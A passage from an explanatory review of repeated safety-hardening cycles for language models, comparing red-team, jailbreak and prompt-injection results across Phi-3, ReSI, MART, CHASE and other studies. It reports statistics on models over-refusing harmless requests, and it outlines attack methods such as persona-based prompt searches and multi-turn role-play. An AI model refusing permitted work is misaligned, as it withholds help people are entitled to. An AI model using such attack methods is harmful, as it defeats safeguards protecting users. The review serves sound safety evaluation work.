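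General-task data consists of ordinary requests and good answers, and it preserves the model's abilities outside safety. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with settings they had chosen for a Qwen model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. That is close to guessing, since most questions on the test have ten possible answers. A3 then devoted 85% of the training to general data, which prevented the drop but left little room for safety training, and the failure rate fell by only slightly more than two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety examples into the main post-training data instead of adding them afterwards, but this isn't possible for someone who adopts a finished model.

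The third ingredient is replay, which means training again on examples from earlier safety rounds so that the model keeps what it learned from them. All three appear in DeepSeek's last accepted round. Of its 8,400 examples, 2,381 were harmful requests, 4,339 were harmless counterparts and 1,680 were general tasks. Replays made up 1,680 of the harmful and harmless examples. The share of harmless requests rose from 15% of the data in the first round to 52% in this one.

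### When people choose what to fix

Microsoft used a slower, largely manual cycle for Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models from April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle and divides it into five stages.

1. The training team assembled safety data from public collections and wrote new examples for problems that had come up in testing.
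2. They trained the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
3. They ran safety and quality tests on the resulting checkpoints and chose the most promising as release candidates.
4. A separate Microsoft red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to get harmful content out of the candidates.
5. The teams used the test scores and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses for the next round of training.

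The red team worked independently of the people who trained the model, and its categories of harm did not have to match those in the training data. It played both a casual user who asks for harmful content and a more skilled one who uses known jailbreaks. Some of the work was automated, but the team checked and corrected the automatic scores by hand. It also considered things that a scanner doesn't score, such as whether a conversation might make a user uncomfortable, and its findings helped determine what to fix next.

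This arrangement is better than ReSI at finding problems that nobody has yet turned into a test, because ReSI's gate only covers what its tests measure. However, others cannot easily repeat it. The Phi-3 team weighed safety against quality case by case and published no threshold for accepting a candidate, whereas anyone can check a ReSI update against its three conditions.

### Why a failure rate needs an over-refusal rate beside it

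A fall in the failure rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at recognising harmful requests or just refuses more of everything, since a model that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero.

Models that refuse more harmless prompts are often no safer. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). On one of their test sets, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

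Within a single model, applying one training method more strongly usually involves a trade-off. *TRACE* (2026) uses an adjustable penalty to defend against multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, going from the weakest setting to the strongest reduced the average multi-turn ASR from 31.3% to 23.6%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 12.2% to 47.5%. The largest increase in refusals came at the last step, when doubling the penalty more than doubled them. A developer who saw only the attack results would probably choose the strongest setting.

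These findings are compatible because more of the same training tends to increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but models differ in how well they learned to distinguish the two. Better data or a better method can therefore reduce both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals, as the paired examples do.

Over-refusal is also easier to measure than harmfulness. Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges agreed closely on which harmless requests a model had refused, but much less on which responses were harmful.

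### What Phi-3 and ReSI gave up

The Phi-3 team used XSTest to measure how often its models refused 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
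| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small did very well in the first column but refused 66 of the 250 harmless prompts. The table broadly fits the trade-off that the Phi-3 team describes between the columns. Llama-3 is the exception, because it refused more harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium but far fewer harmless ones. This suggests that those two models' over-refusal wasn't simply a result of their safety. The results cover only the finished models, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal came from the break-fix cycle.

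Zheng and colleagues do give scores before and after hardening. They also hardened the same models with two other methods, A3 and MAGIC. MAGIC trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and it could not run on Safin. In the table below, XSTest is the share of harmless prompts answered in full, GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and IFEval tests instruction following. Higher scores are better throughout.

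| Model and training | XSTest | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 96.0% | 83.84% | 85.7% | 94.48% |
| Qwen, A3 | 91.6% | 86.36% | 85.0% | 94.96% |
| Qwen, MAGIC | 92.0% | 86.87% | 86.0% | 94.72% |
| Qwen, ReSI | 98.8% | 86.87% | 84.9% | 93.17% |
| Ministral, before | 96.0% | 71.21% | 73.4% | 86.45% |
| Ministral, A3 | 90.4% | 66.67% | 68.7% | 81.77% |
| Ministral, MAGIC | 83.6% | 68.18% | 70.5% | 79.38% |
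| Ministral, ReSI | 93.2% | 66.16% | 70.1% | 84.77% |
| DeepSeek, before | 96.4% | 87.37% | 87.2% | 95.76% |
| DeepSeek, A3 | 92.4% | 88.38% | 86.1% | 93.88% |
| DeepSeek, MAGIC | 97.2% | 81.31% | 80.4% | 92.09% |
| DeepSeek, ReSI | 98.4% | 88.38% | 86.3% | 93.69% |
| Safin, before | 88.4% | 72.22% | 77.1% | 90.05% |
| Safin, A3 | 84.8% | 73.74% | 77.4% | 86.09% |
| Safin, ReSI | 85.6% | 73.74% | 79.4% | 88.25% |

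On harmless requests, ReSI did better than the alternatives on all four models. Compliance rose for Qwen and DeepSeek and fell by 2.8 points for Ministral and Safin. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the gate used some of the same XSTest prompts to choose the models. XSTest may also miss the worst over-refusal, because it mostly contains short, plain questions. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, over-refusal was far higher on harmless prompts that resembled attacks than on ordinary ones.

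Ministral lost the most capability. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 71.21% to 66.16%, which is ten fewer correct answers out of 198. A drop of that size in a single run could be partly chance, but the loss is probably real because its MMLU-Pro score also fell, by 3.3 points on 1,000 questions, and both A3 and MAGIC lowered the same two scores. The gate didn't prevent the loss because neither test is among its three conditions.

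Neither Ministral's accepted recipes nor Qwen's contained general-task data, yet Qwen lost less than a point on MMLU-Pro and gained on GPQA-Diamond. The missing data alone therefore doesn't explain Ministral's loss. Some models may be more easily damaged by fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues found with Llama. A developer can't assume that a recipe harmless to one model will be harmless to another.

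Searching for a training recipe also takes compute. With ReSI's default settings, one round can involve ten short training runs. The two shortlisted recipes can then each need up to four full runs of supervised fine-tuning and four of reinforcement learning. One accepted update can therefore take up to 26 training runs, in addition to generating and judging the attacks.

Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of the cost. Their system uses five AI agents to invent training methods for small models. Each method takes about 30 minutes of training on one high-end Nvidia H200 chip. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so running all five for the maximum of 48 hours costs about $960. Trying roughly 150 methods adds about 75 hours of chip time. This is cheap compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid human experts, though larger models would need much more computing. The best of 150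 noisy scores will also tend to overstate how well that method works.

### How a new update can undo an earlier fix

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other things. When the training data contains only new attacks, nothing in the training penalises changes in how the model responds to old ones. An update can therefore fix the new failures but bring back some that an earlier round had removed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), later training can make a model lose safe behaviour even when the data is harmless.

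Replay makes forgetting less likely because the old examples pull the model back towards its earlier responses. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) says replay methods have had considerable success but lack formal guarantees. Of the four accepted ReSI updates that came after a model's first round, only two included replayed examples, which made up 44% of the data for Ministral and 20% for DeepSeek.

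The loop may also catch weaknesses that replay misses. *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which applies ReSI to a newer version of Safin, notes that each round collects fresh attacks on the current model. These can expose weaknesses that the previous update introduced. But if no candidate in the next round passes the gate, ReSI keeps the current model and the weakness remains.

Small losses can also build up over several rounds, so the gate compares each candidate's helpfulness with the initial model's. Suppose a model starts by answering 96% of harmless requests and loses 2.5 percentage points in every round. A gate that compared each candidate with the previous model and allowed a three-point drop would accept every update, and after four rounds the model would answer only 86%. ReSI's gate requires at least 93% in every round, so it would accept the first update, at 93.5%, and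 reject the second, at 91%.

This protection has not always worked. In *Safin-1.5*, one starting model answered 95.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts before ReSI and 86.8% afterwards, a loss of 8.4 points. The gate may have missed this because it tested only a sample of the prompts, or because it used the original Safin-1, which scored 88.4%, as the initial model. Measured from Safin-1, the loss would be only 1.6 points, within the three-point limit.

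Earlier safety fixes don't get the same protection. When ReSI switches to the H-CoT prompts, it allows the failure rate on WildJailbreak to rise by up to two points from the current model's rate, so two such rounds could add four points without breaking the rule. A developer could prevent this by setting the limit relative to the lowest rate reached so far. It would also help to keep every prompt that had ever succeeded and test each new candidate on all of them.

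## How much failure is left after one cycle?

Published failure rates after one cycle range from about 1% to 100%, and much of that range comes from how developers tested the model after training. In a fixed re-test, they send the trained model the original prompts again, or others from the same collection. In a renewed search, an attacker looks for new prompts that make the trained model fail. NVIDIA has published fixed re-tests of its safety recipe. A study from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin used both kinds of test on the same three models.

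### NVIDIA's safety recipe

In 2025 NVIDIA published a recipe for companies that want to build AI agents on open-weight models. It has four steps.

1. Test the model's content safety, security and accuracy.
2. Fine-tune the model on safety data and repeat the tests.
3. Deploy it with NVIDIA's software.
4. Add guardrails, which are separate programs and models that block harmful prompts and responses while the model runs.

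The published scores are for the model before and after the second step, so they don't include any benefit from guardrails. This is the right comparison for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights don't have to run the guardrails.

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, the page for the software that carries out the recipe, describes supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of four datasets, with example responses generated by the target model or a closely related one. NVIDIA lists six datasets but doesn't say which four it mixed. Two of the six, the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2 and WildGuardMix, also supply test prompts. If either was in the mixture, the test prompts probably resembled the training prompts, and the scores would be a less reliable guide to how the model responds to other prompts.

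For content safety, one of NVIDIA's own models judged the responses to the Nemotron prompts, and WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, judged the rest. For security, NVIDIA ran garak.

### What NVIDIA's scores imply

The content safety score rose from 88% to 94%, which NVIDIA calls a 6% improvement. If the score is the share of responses that the judges considered safe, the failure rate halved from 12% to 6%, and NVIDIA's description understates the improvement.

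The residual rate of 6% is still hard to interpret. NVIDIA doesn't give separate results for the two test sets, so the rate could be well above 6% on one of them. It also doesn't give the judges' error rates. If the judges caught 97% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable responses, the true failure rates would be about 10.5% before training and 4.2% after. NVIDIA reports no measurable loss of accuracy, but it doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from over-refusal.

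The security score rose from 56% to 63%. The score is the share of garak's probes on which the model does better than average, presumably the average of the reference models behind garak's Z-scores, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of attacks succeed.

| | Before | After | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged unsafe | 12% | 6% | −6 points | −50% |
| Probes on which the model is not above average | 44% | 37% | −7 points | −16% |

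The second row doesn't give enough information to calculate an attack success rate. Suppose the reference models pass one probe 25% of the time on average. A model that improves from 24% to 26% now counts as above average, even though 74% of attacks still succeed. On an easier probe, where the reference average is 98%, a model would get no credit for improving from 40% to 95%. The score could even rise while the overall attack success rate got worse, if the model moved just above the average on a few probes and did worse on many others without crossing it. The pass rates for each probe would have shown how often attacks still succeed.

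Other developers can't easily reproduce the scores because NVIDIA doesn't name the base model or training settings behind them in its post, on the software's page or in the project's README. NVIDIA mentions Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the README's terms of use, but doesn't connect it with the scores.

NVIDIA has since retired the software and stopped actively maintaining it on April 22, 2026, according to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. NVIDIA recommends three tools instead: NeMo Auditor for scanning, NeMo Guardrails for protecting a model while it runs, and Safe Synthesizer for generating training data. As described there, none of them does the retraining. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* explains that NeMo Auditor, still in early access, uses garak to run its tests.

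### How much comes from the safety data?

A before-and-after comparison can also lead readers to credit safety data with changes that other fine-tuning would have produced. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by training some copies of their models only on ordinary harmless prompts, paired with the models' own responses. The results for Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller of their two models, show why this control matters.

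| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Attacks only | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Attacks and harmless prompts, 1:1 | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Fine-tuning on data that contained no attacks lowered the failure rate by more than eight percentage points. Without this control, the attack data would have seemed responsible for the whole drop. The effect is not general, because the same control raised the failure rate of the larger Llama-3-8B from 11.5% to 12.8%.

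The size of the improvement also depended on the test set. The mixture of attacks and harmless prompts more than halved Llama-3-8B's failure rate on WildJailbreak, but reduced its rate on attack prompts from WildGuardMix only slightly, from 3.2% to 2.9%.

### A fixed test and a new search on the same models

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacking model a list of strategies and a set of personas, such as a student or a doctor. For each persona, the attacker revised its prompts for up to ten rounds in response to the target's answers. The search on each goal ended as soon as one persona succeeded, so the success rate is per goal.

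The researchers collected 300 successful attack prompts, six for each of 50 harmful goals. The prompts seem to come from searches against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the study is a looser version of a hardening cycle than one that trains a model on its own failures. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of three other open-weight models. With the adapter, each model was trained to answer attacks with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the strategies used. The training data included no harmless prompts.

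The fixed test consisted of 400 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench and 400 ordinary prompts from another collection. Morasso and colleagues write that detection of harmful prompts rose to between 96% and 100%, but their detailed results show this only for Granite and Qwen. Llama refused 346 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, or 86.5%. The table gives the results at the end of training.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts not refused, before | After | Ordinary prompts refused, before | After |
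|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 63.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A developer who stopped here would probably consider Granite and Qwen almost fixed, apart from some over-refusal. Morasso and colleagues then repeated the persona-based search on all three target models, using three different attacking models.

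| Target | Attacker | Goals reached, before | After | Queries per goal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 75.9% | 57 | 309 |
| | Granite 3.3 8B | 100% | 33.7% | 85 | 433 |
| | Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 100% | 51.1% | 57 | 400 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7% | 14.0% | 177 | 441 |
| | Granite 3.3 8B | 48.7% | 8.0% | 367 | 491 |
| | Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 61.3% | 31.3% | 334 | 398 |
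| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 97.0% | 29 | 82 |
| | Granite 3.3 8B | 100% | 100% | 34 | 140 |
| | Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 100% | 97.3% | 38 | 151 |

Granite refused 99% of the fixed jailbreak prompts, but attackers still achieved between a third and three-quarters of the goals. Qwen improved by 30 to 77 points, depending on the attacker. The paper's appendix gives a wider range, 17 to 83 points, because it subtracts one attacker's result from another's. Llama remained almost completely open to attack. This may be partly because its adapter had half the rank of the other two models' adapters, which limits how much training can change.

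However, a much smaller share of queries to Llama worked after training, which the per-goal rates don't show. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, this share (working prompts divided by queries) fell from 26% to 3.7%, and with the other two attackers it fell from 15–18% to about 1.5%. Training made successes about seven to twelve times rarer, but the search was long enough to find one anyway. For someone who runs the model on their own computer, needing 82 to 151 queries instead of about 30 is a minor inconvenience. Granite's attackers needed five to seven times as many queries as before, which is still only a few hundred.

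The Granite and Qwen figures are less certain than they appear in the table. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, Qwen's result averaged 14% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. For the trained Granite model, three runs on 50 goals should give 150 attempts per attacker, but the confidence intervals are as wide as those expected from about 85 attempts for two of the attackers and about 45 for the third. Some goals may therefore be missing from those averages.

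Judge errors could also inflate these per-goal rates. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 430 queries per goal would produce at least one false success on about 35% of goals, which is close to Granite's lowest result. But the same judge flagged fewer than one in 5,000 of Qwen's responses to one attacker, including real successes. Unless the judge is wrong much more often on Granite's responses, most of the successes against Granite are probably real.

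It is also unclear how well these rates apply to other harmful goals. The training data covered 50 goals, and the only goals that Morasso and colleagues name for their searches are a 50-goal subset of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They don't mention keeping any goals out of training, so the training and the second search probably shared goals. Because the training refusals named the goals, the models may have learned to recognise those 50 in particular, and the residual rate on new goals could be higher. The good results on HarmBench suggest that Granite and Qwen learned something more general, but only a search on new goals would show how much.

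### Why a new search finds more

Some of the gap between Granite's two results comes from the number of attempts. The fixed test counted single prompts, while the search could send hundreds for the same goal. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts per goal would succeed at least once on about 95% of goals. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the attackers had adapted to the trained model.

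*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because both tests allowed similar numbers of attempts. The researchers studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads for a user. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 examples with each of three methods. Meta-SecAlign uses preference optimisation, GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and SecOPD, their own method, scores each token of the response separately.

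The fixed test used six standard types of injection and counted a case as a failure if any of them worked. For the renewed test, Peng and colleagues trained a new attacking model against each version of Qwen and allowed it ten attempts per case.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
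| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |

The extra attempts explain little of the difference. If the six fixed attacks had been independent and equally likely to succeed, increasing their number to ten would have raised Meta-SecAlign's rate from 28.9% to only about 43%. Most of the remaining rise to 94% probably comes from the attacker learning which instructions the trained model still followed. Attacks described as "adaptive" aren't always strong, though. A simpler attack that Peng and colleagues had adjusted to Qwen's message format succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 5.5% of the time.

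These results concern simulated prompt injections, so they may not carry over exactly to models trained on jailbreaks from a scan. But they show that a model can keep almost all of its weakness while its score on a fixed test improves by 70 points.

A training method that does better on fixed tests can do worse against an attacker that adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two methods that teach a model to respond to a manipulated prompt as it would to the clean one. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a newly trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that had done better on fixed tests, and 37.0% against the other. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had done well on fixed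 attacks. Those adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so the figure is not an estimate for cases in general.

Repeating the attack search after training can also confirm that the training worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on data from an automated search for attacks, then ran the same search on the trained model for 2,000 iterations. The search's success rate was substantially lower than before.

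Developers have good reasons to run both tests. A fixed re-test takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and shows whether training removed the known failures. A renewed search better shows what an attacker can still do, but its result depends on the attacker as well as the budget. Before Qwen's training, Llama 3.3 70B was the most successful of the three attackers in the persona-based study. Afterwards it reached 14% of the goals, while the much smaller Granite 4.0 H Tiny reached 31%. A developer who had repeated the search with only Llama would have reported less than half the failure rate found with Granite.

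## How much failure is left after several cycles?

Further hardening cycles usually lower the failure rate, though later cycles tend to remove less than the first. The remaining rate ranges from almost zero on some fixed tests to more than 40% of goals when an attacker can plan a conversation around the model's responses. Developers often publish only the first and last rates, so it is hard to tell how much each cycle contributed.

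### Phi-3

Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of the break-fix cycle in 2024. To measure the overall effect, the developers tested the models before and after those rounds on prompts the red team had used. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that the amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average, so about a quarter of it remained.

The prompts used may make this result look better than it is. The red team's findings helped shape the training data, so the models had probably trained on examples written to fix some of the same failures. The comparison also covers all the rounds together. The developers write that repeating the cycle addressed many more risks than a single fine-tuning run usually can, but they don't report a failure rate after the first round to show how many more.

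Microsoft also tested the finished models in automated conversations, in which a language model played a hostile user and GPT-4 rated the harm in the responses from 0 to 7. When the user asked for harmful content directly, 0.3% to 1.0% of the samples from the three Phi-3 models were rated 3 or higher. When the user asked for a summary of harmful content, the rate was 10.0% to 11.2%. On jailbreaks, where any rating above 0 counted as a failure, the rate was 10.7% to 12.3%. Even after several rounds, this was only three to five points better than the 15.6% jailbreak rate of Mistral 7B, which refused just 4% of the harmful prompts on XSTest.

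In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor to Phi-3. Fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English tested it by hand. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several messages drew out violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. The red team gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often this worked. The team had already used multi-turn attacks on the original Phi-3 models, so it knew to look for this kind of weakness.

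### Results after each round

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure rate for every round. The target model started as Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which the team had trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. In each round, an attacking model wrote new prompts similar to its earlier successes, and the target answered them. Two reward models then scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that were both safe and helpful became training data for the target. The target therefore learned mostly from attacks it had handled well.

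The table gives the share of responses that the safety reward model classified as unsafe. SafeEval is a set of 752 prompts from the same source as the initial training prompts, and Anthropic Harmless is a public set of 2,312.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
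| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The first round reduced the failure rate by more percentage points than the other three rounds combined on both fixed tests. The fourth round corrected only eight more responses on SafeEval and nine on Anthropic Harmless.

If every round removed the same share $q$ of the remaining failures, a model with an initial rate of $r_0$ would have this rate after $t$ rounds:

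$$r_t = r_0(1-q)^t$$

The results on Anthropic Harmless don't fit this pattern. The four rounds removed 44%, 34%, 27% and 5% of the remaining failures. A developer who assumed after two rounds that each later round would also remove 34% would have predicted a final failure rate of 4.4%, but the actual rate was 6.9%. Estimating from early rounds how many more a model needs is therefore risky.

The attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often in the second round than in the first, even though the model's results on both fixed tests improved by about a third. The attacker was improving too. By the fourth round, its prompts worked 10.21% of the time, about twice the rate on SafeEval. The same gap between a fixed re-test and a new search for prompts that work appears after a single cycle.

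The same reward model selected the training data and produced all of these rates. People checked only the first and last models, with quite different results.

| Test and judge | Before | After round 4 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval, reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | 85% |
| SafeEval, people | 17.2% | 8.0% | 54% |
| Anthropic Harmless, reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% | 74% |
| Anthropic Harmless, people | 12.1% | 4.9% | 60% |

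The target may have learned to score well with the reward model without becoming equally safe. However, people also found about twice as many failures as the reward model did in SafeEval responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained separately, so the reward model probably misses some failures in any fairly safe model. Because nobody labelled the responses from the middle rounds by hand, the decline could be quite different if measured by human judgments.

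Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer produced enough successful prompts to train on. People still judged 8% of the SafeEval responses harmful, so the shortage of successful prompts did not mean that few failures were left. Ge and colleagues suggest adding other attack methods or human testers to go further.

### Later rounds against different attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. Its attacker started with no example jailbreaks and used reinforcement learning to find which rewordings of a harmful request worked. *CHASE* then tested the target on 200 harmful requests, using five other attack methods that had supplied no training data.

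The study's main measure is a harm score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other responses score higher if they are specific and convincing. The first row of the table below is the published average for all five attacks. The other rows are averages calculated from the study's detailed results. PAIR is an attack that rewrites its prompt in response to the target's refusals.

| Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
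|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, all five attacks | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Responses not refused, all five attacks | 67.0% | 48.5% | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Harm score, PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| Responses not refused, PAIR | 90.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 54.0% |

The average harm score fell less with each round, by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047. But the first round hardly changed how often the model refused PAIR's prompts, and the second had a much larger effect. A developer who stopped after one round because the model still answered 87% of PAIR's prompts would have missed most of the improvement.

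The final harm score of 0.115 is an average, not the share of attacks that succeed. The model still gave some kind of answer to about a quarter of all attack prompts and to more than half of PAIR's. Many of those answers were vague or unconvincing, so fewer would help an attacker, but the average doesn't show how many.

The model refused fewer translated requests after the first round and had barely recovered by the third. Markasserithodi and colleagues translated 100 of the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The original model refused 92% of them, compared with 77% after the first round and 79% after the third. The training attacks were probably in English, so later rounds would have done little to expose the problem.

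The attacker got 51% of its prompts past the target's refusals in the first round and 76% in the third, when it had trained against a twice-hardened target. Over the same period, the harm score of the responses fell from 0.47 to 0.22, meaning the answers became less useful to the attacker. Hardening would appear to have made the model more vulnerable if we looked only at the raw attack success rate.

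Some of the improvement probably came from over-refusal. The hardened model answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and 8% of those set in games or fiction, although it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. These figures seem to describe the model after the first round. Without the same test after the second and third rounds, we can't tell whether the later gains came from better judgment or from more refusals.

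The kinds of attack that succeed can also change between rounds. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that already had strong defences against jailbreaks. The attacker initially reached 73% of its goals, and two rounds of training cut this to 7%. Fiction and role-play accounted for about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical language and hypothetical or indirect questions made up nearly half. Testing the updated model only with the attacks that had worked best before would have missed most of the attacks that still worked.

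### What ReSI left behind

ReSI's results cover newer and more capable models. Zheng and colleagues tested each one with 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 400 from HarmBench and 50 from H-CoT. They also ran X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack, on 159 harmful goals. In X-Teaming, one language model plans how to approach a goal, and another writes the messages and revises them as the conversation develops. The attack uses up to ten plans of up to seven turns each, and it succeeds on a goal if any response gets the judge's highest harm score.

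The table gives the attack success rate for each model before and after ReSI, and after the two other training methods, A3 and MAGIC.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 11.05% | 3.75% | 72% | 80.50% |
| Qwen, A3 | 4.55% | 0.50% | 40% | 64.15% |
| Qwen, MAGIC | 0.40% | 0.25% | 32% | 16.98% |
| Qwen, ReSI | 0.45% | 0.00% | 4% | 16.98% |
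| Ministral, before | 85.15% | 53.50% | 98% | 100.00% |
| Ministral, A3 | 20.35% | 6.50% | 76% | 95.60% |
| Ministral, MAGIC | 8.85% | 4.75% | 60% | 78.62% |
| Ministral, ReSI | 2.60% | 3.00% | 18% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek, before | 35.15% | 33.25% | 100% | 98.74% |
| DeepSeek, A3 | 1.70% | 4.25% | 20% | 57.23% |
| DeepSeek, MAGIC | 20.70% | 30.25% | 94% | 97.48% |
| DeepSeek, ReSI | 0.70% | 2.00% | 0% | 37.74% |
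| Safin, before | 2.10% | 0.25% | 82% | 64.78% |
| Safin, A3 | 0.70% | 1.00% | 24% | 58.49% |
| Safin, ReSI | 0.35% | 0.25% | 6% | 43.40% |

After ReSI, all four models failed on no more than 3% of the WildJailbreak and HarmBench prompts. Against X-Teaming, their average failure rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, but the attack still succeeded on 27 to 69 of the 159 goals, depending on the model. X-Teaming's success rate is higher partly because it can send dozens of messages for each goal. Even so, the HarmBench results alone give little idea of how vulnerable these models still were.

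The H-CoT rates are probably too optimistic, because ReSI also used these 50 prompts to choose between candidates. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not independent evidence. X-Teaming was not used in training or selection, so it is a better measure of the remaining failures.

ReSI did at least as well as A3 and MAGIC in almost every comparison, but each comparison is based on a single run. MAGIC matched ReSI's X-Teaming result exactly on Qwen but barely reduced the rate on DeepSeek. Such uneven results make it risky to predict how well a method will work on a model it hasn't been tried on. The comparison also can't show how much repeating the cycle helps, because A3 and MAGIC are iterative too.

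For comparison, X-Teaming reached 56.69% of its goals against GPT-5.6-Luna, 76.73% against GLM-5.3, 77.80% against Kimi K3 and 84.85% against Claude Opus 5. The hardened models' rates of 17% to 43% are lower than those of all four leading models, but an attack that succeeds that often is still practical.

### How the rates fell between rounds

How much each accepted round of ReSI reduced failures is unknown. Zheng and colleagues describe the training recipe for each accepted round but give full test results only for the initial and final models. For example, Ministral's X-Teaming rate fell from 100% to 27.67% over two accepted rounds, and either round could have produced nearly all of the improvement.

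By Qwen's second round, ReSI was using H-CoT to compare candidates, so Qwen's WildJailbreak rate had presumably already fallen from 11.05% to below 5%. In a short trial, the most promising recipe gave an H-CoT failure rate of 16%, but the full supervised run, with four times as much data, gave 26%. The rate was 4% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the version ReSI accepted, and 8% after 50 steps. Those last two figures differ by only two prompts, so chance could explain the increase. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the failure rate falls steadily as training continues, even within one round.

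The number of accepted rounds doesn't predict the final rate either. X-Teaming succeeded most often against Safin, which had one round, but it also succeeded more often against DeepSeek, which had three, than against Qwen or Ministral, which had two each. The training method may matter more. The accepted updates for Qwen and Ministral included reinforcement learning, whereas those for DeepSeek and Safin used only supervised fine-tuning on suitable responses. This is only a guess, because there were just four models and they also differed in size, design and initial safety.

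### Safin-1.5

*Safin-1.5*, from October 2026, adds another comparison but doesn't settle what repetition contributes. The developers first changed Safin-1 with REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the network that they can delete before release (see the section on changes to the weights). They then did some ordinary post-training on the resulting model before applying ReSI.

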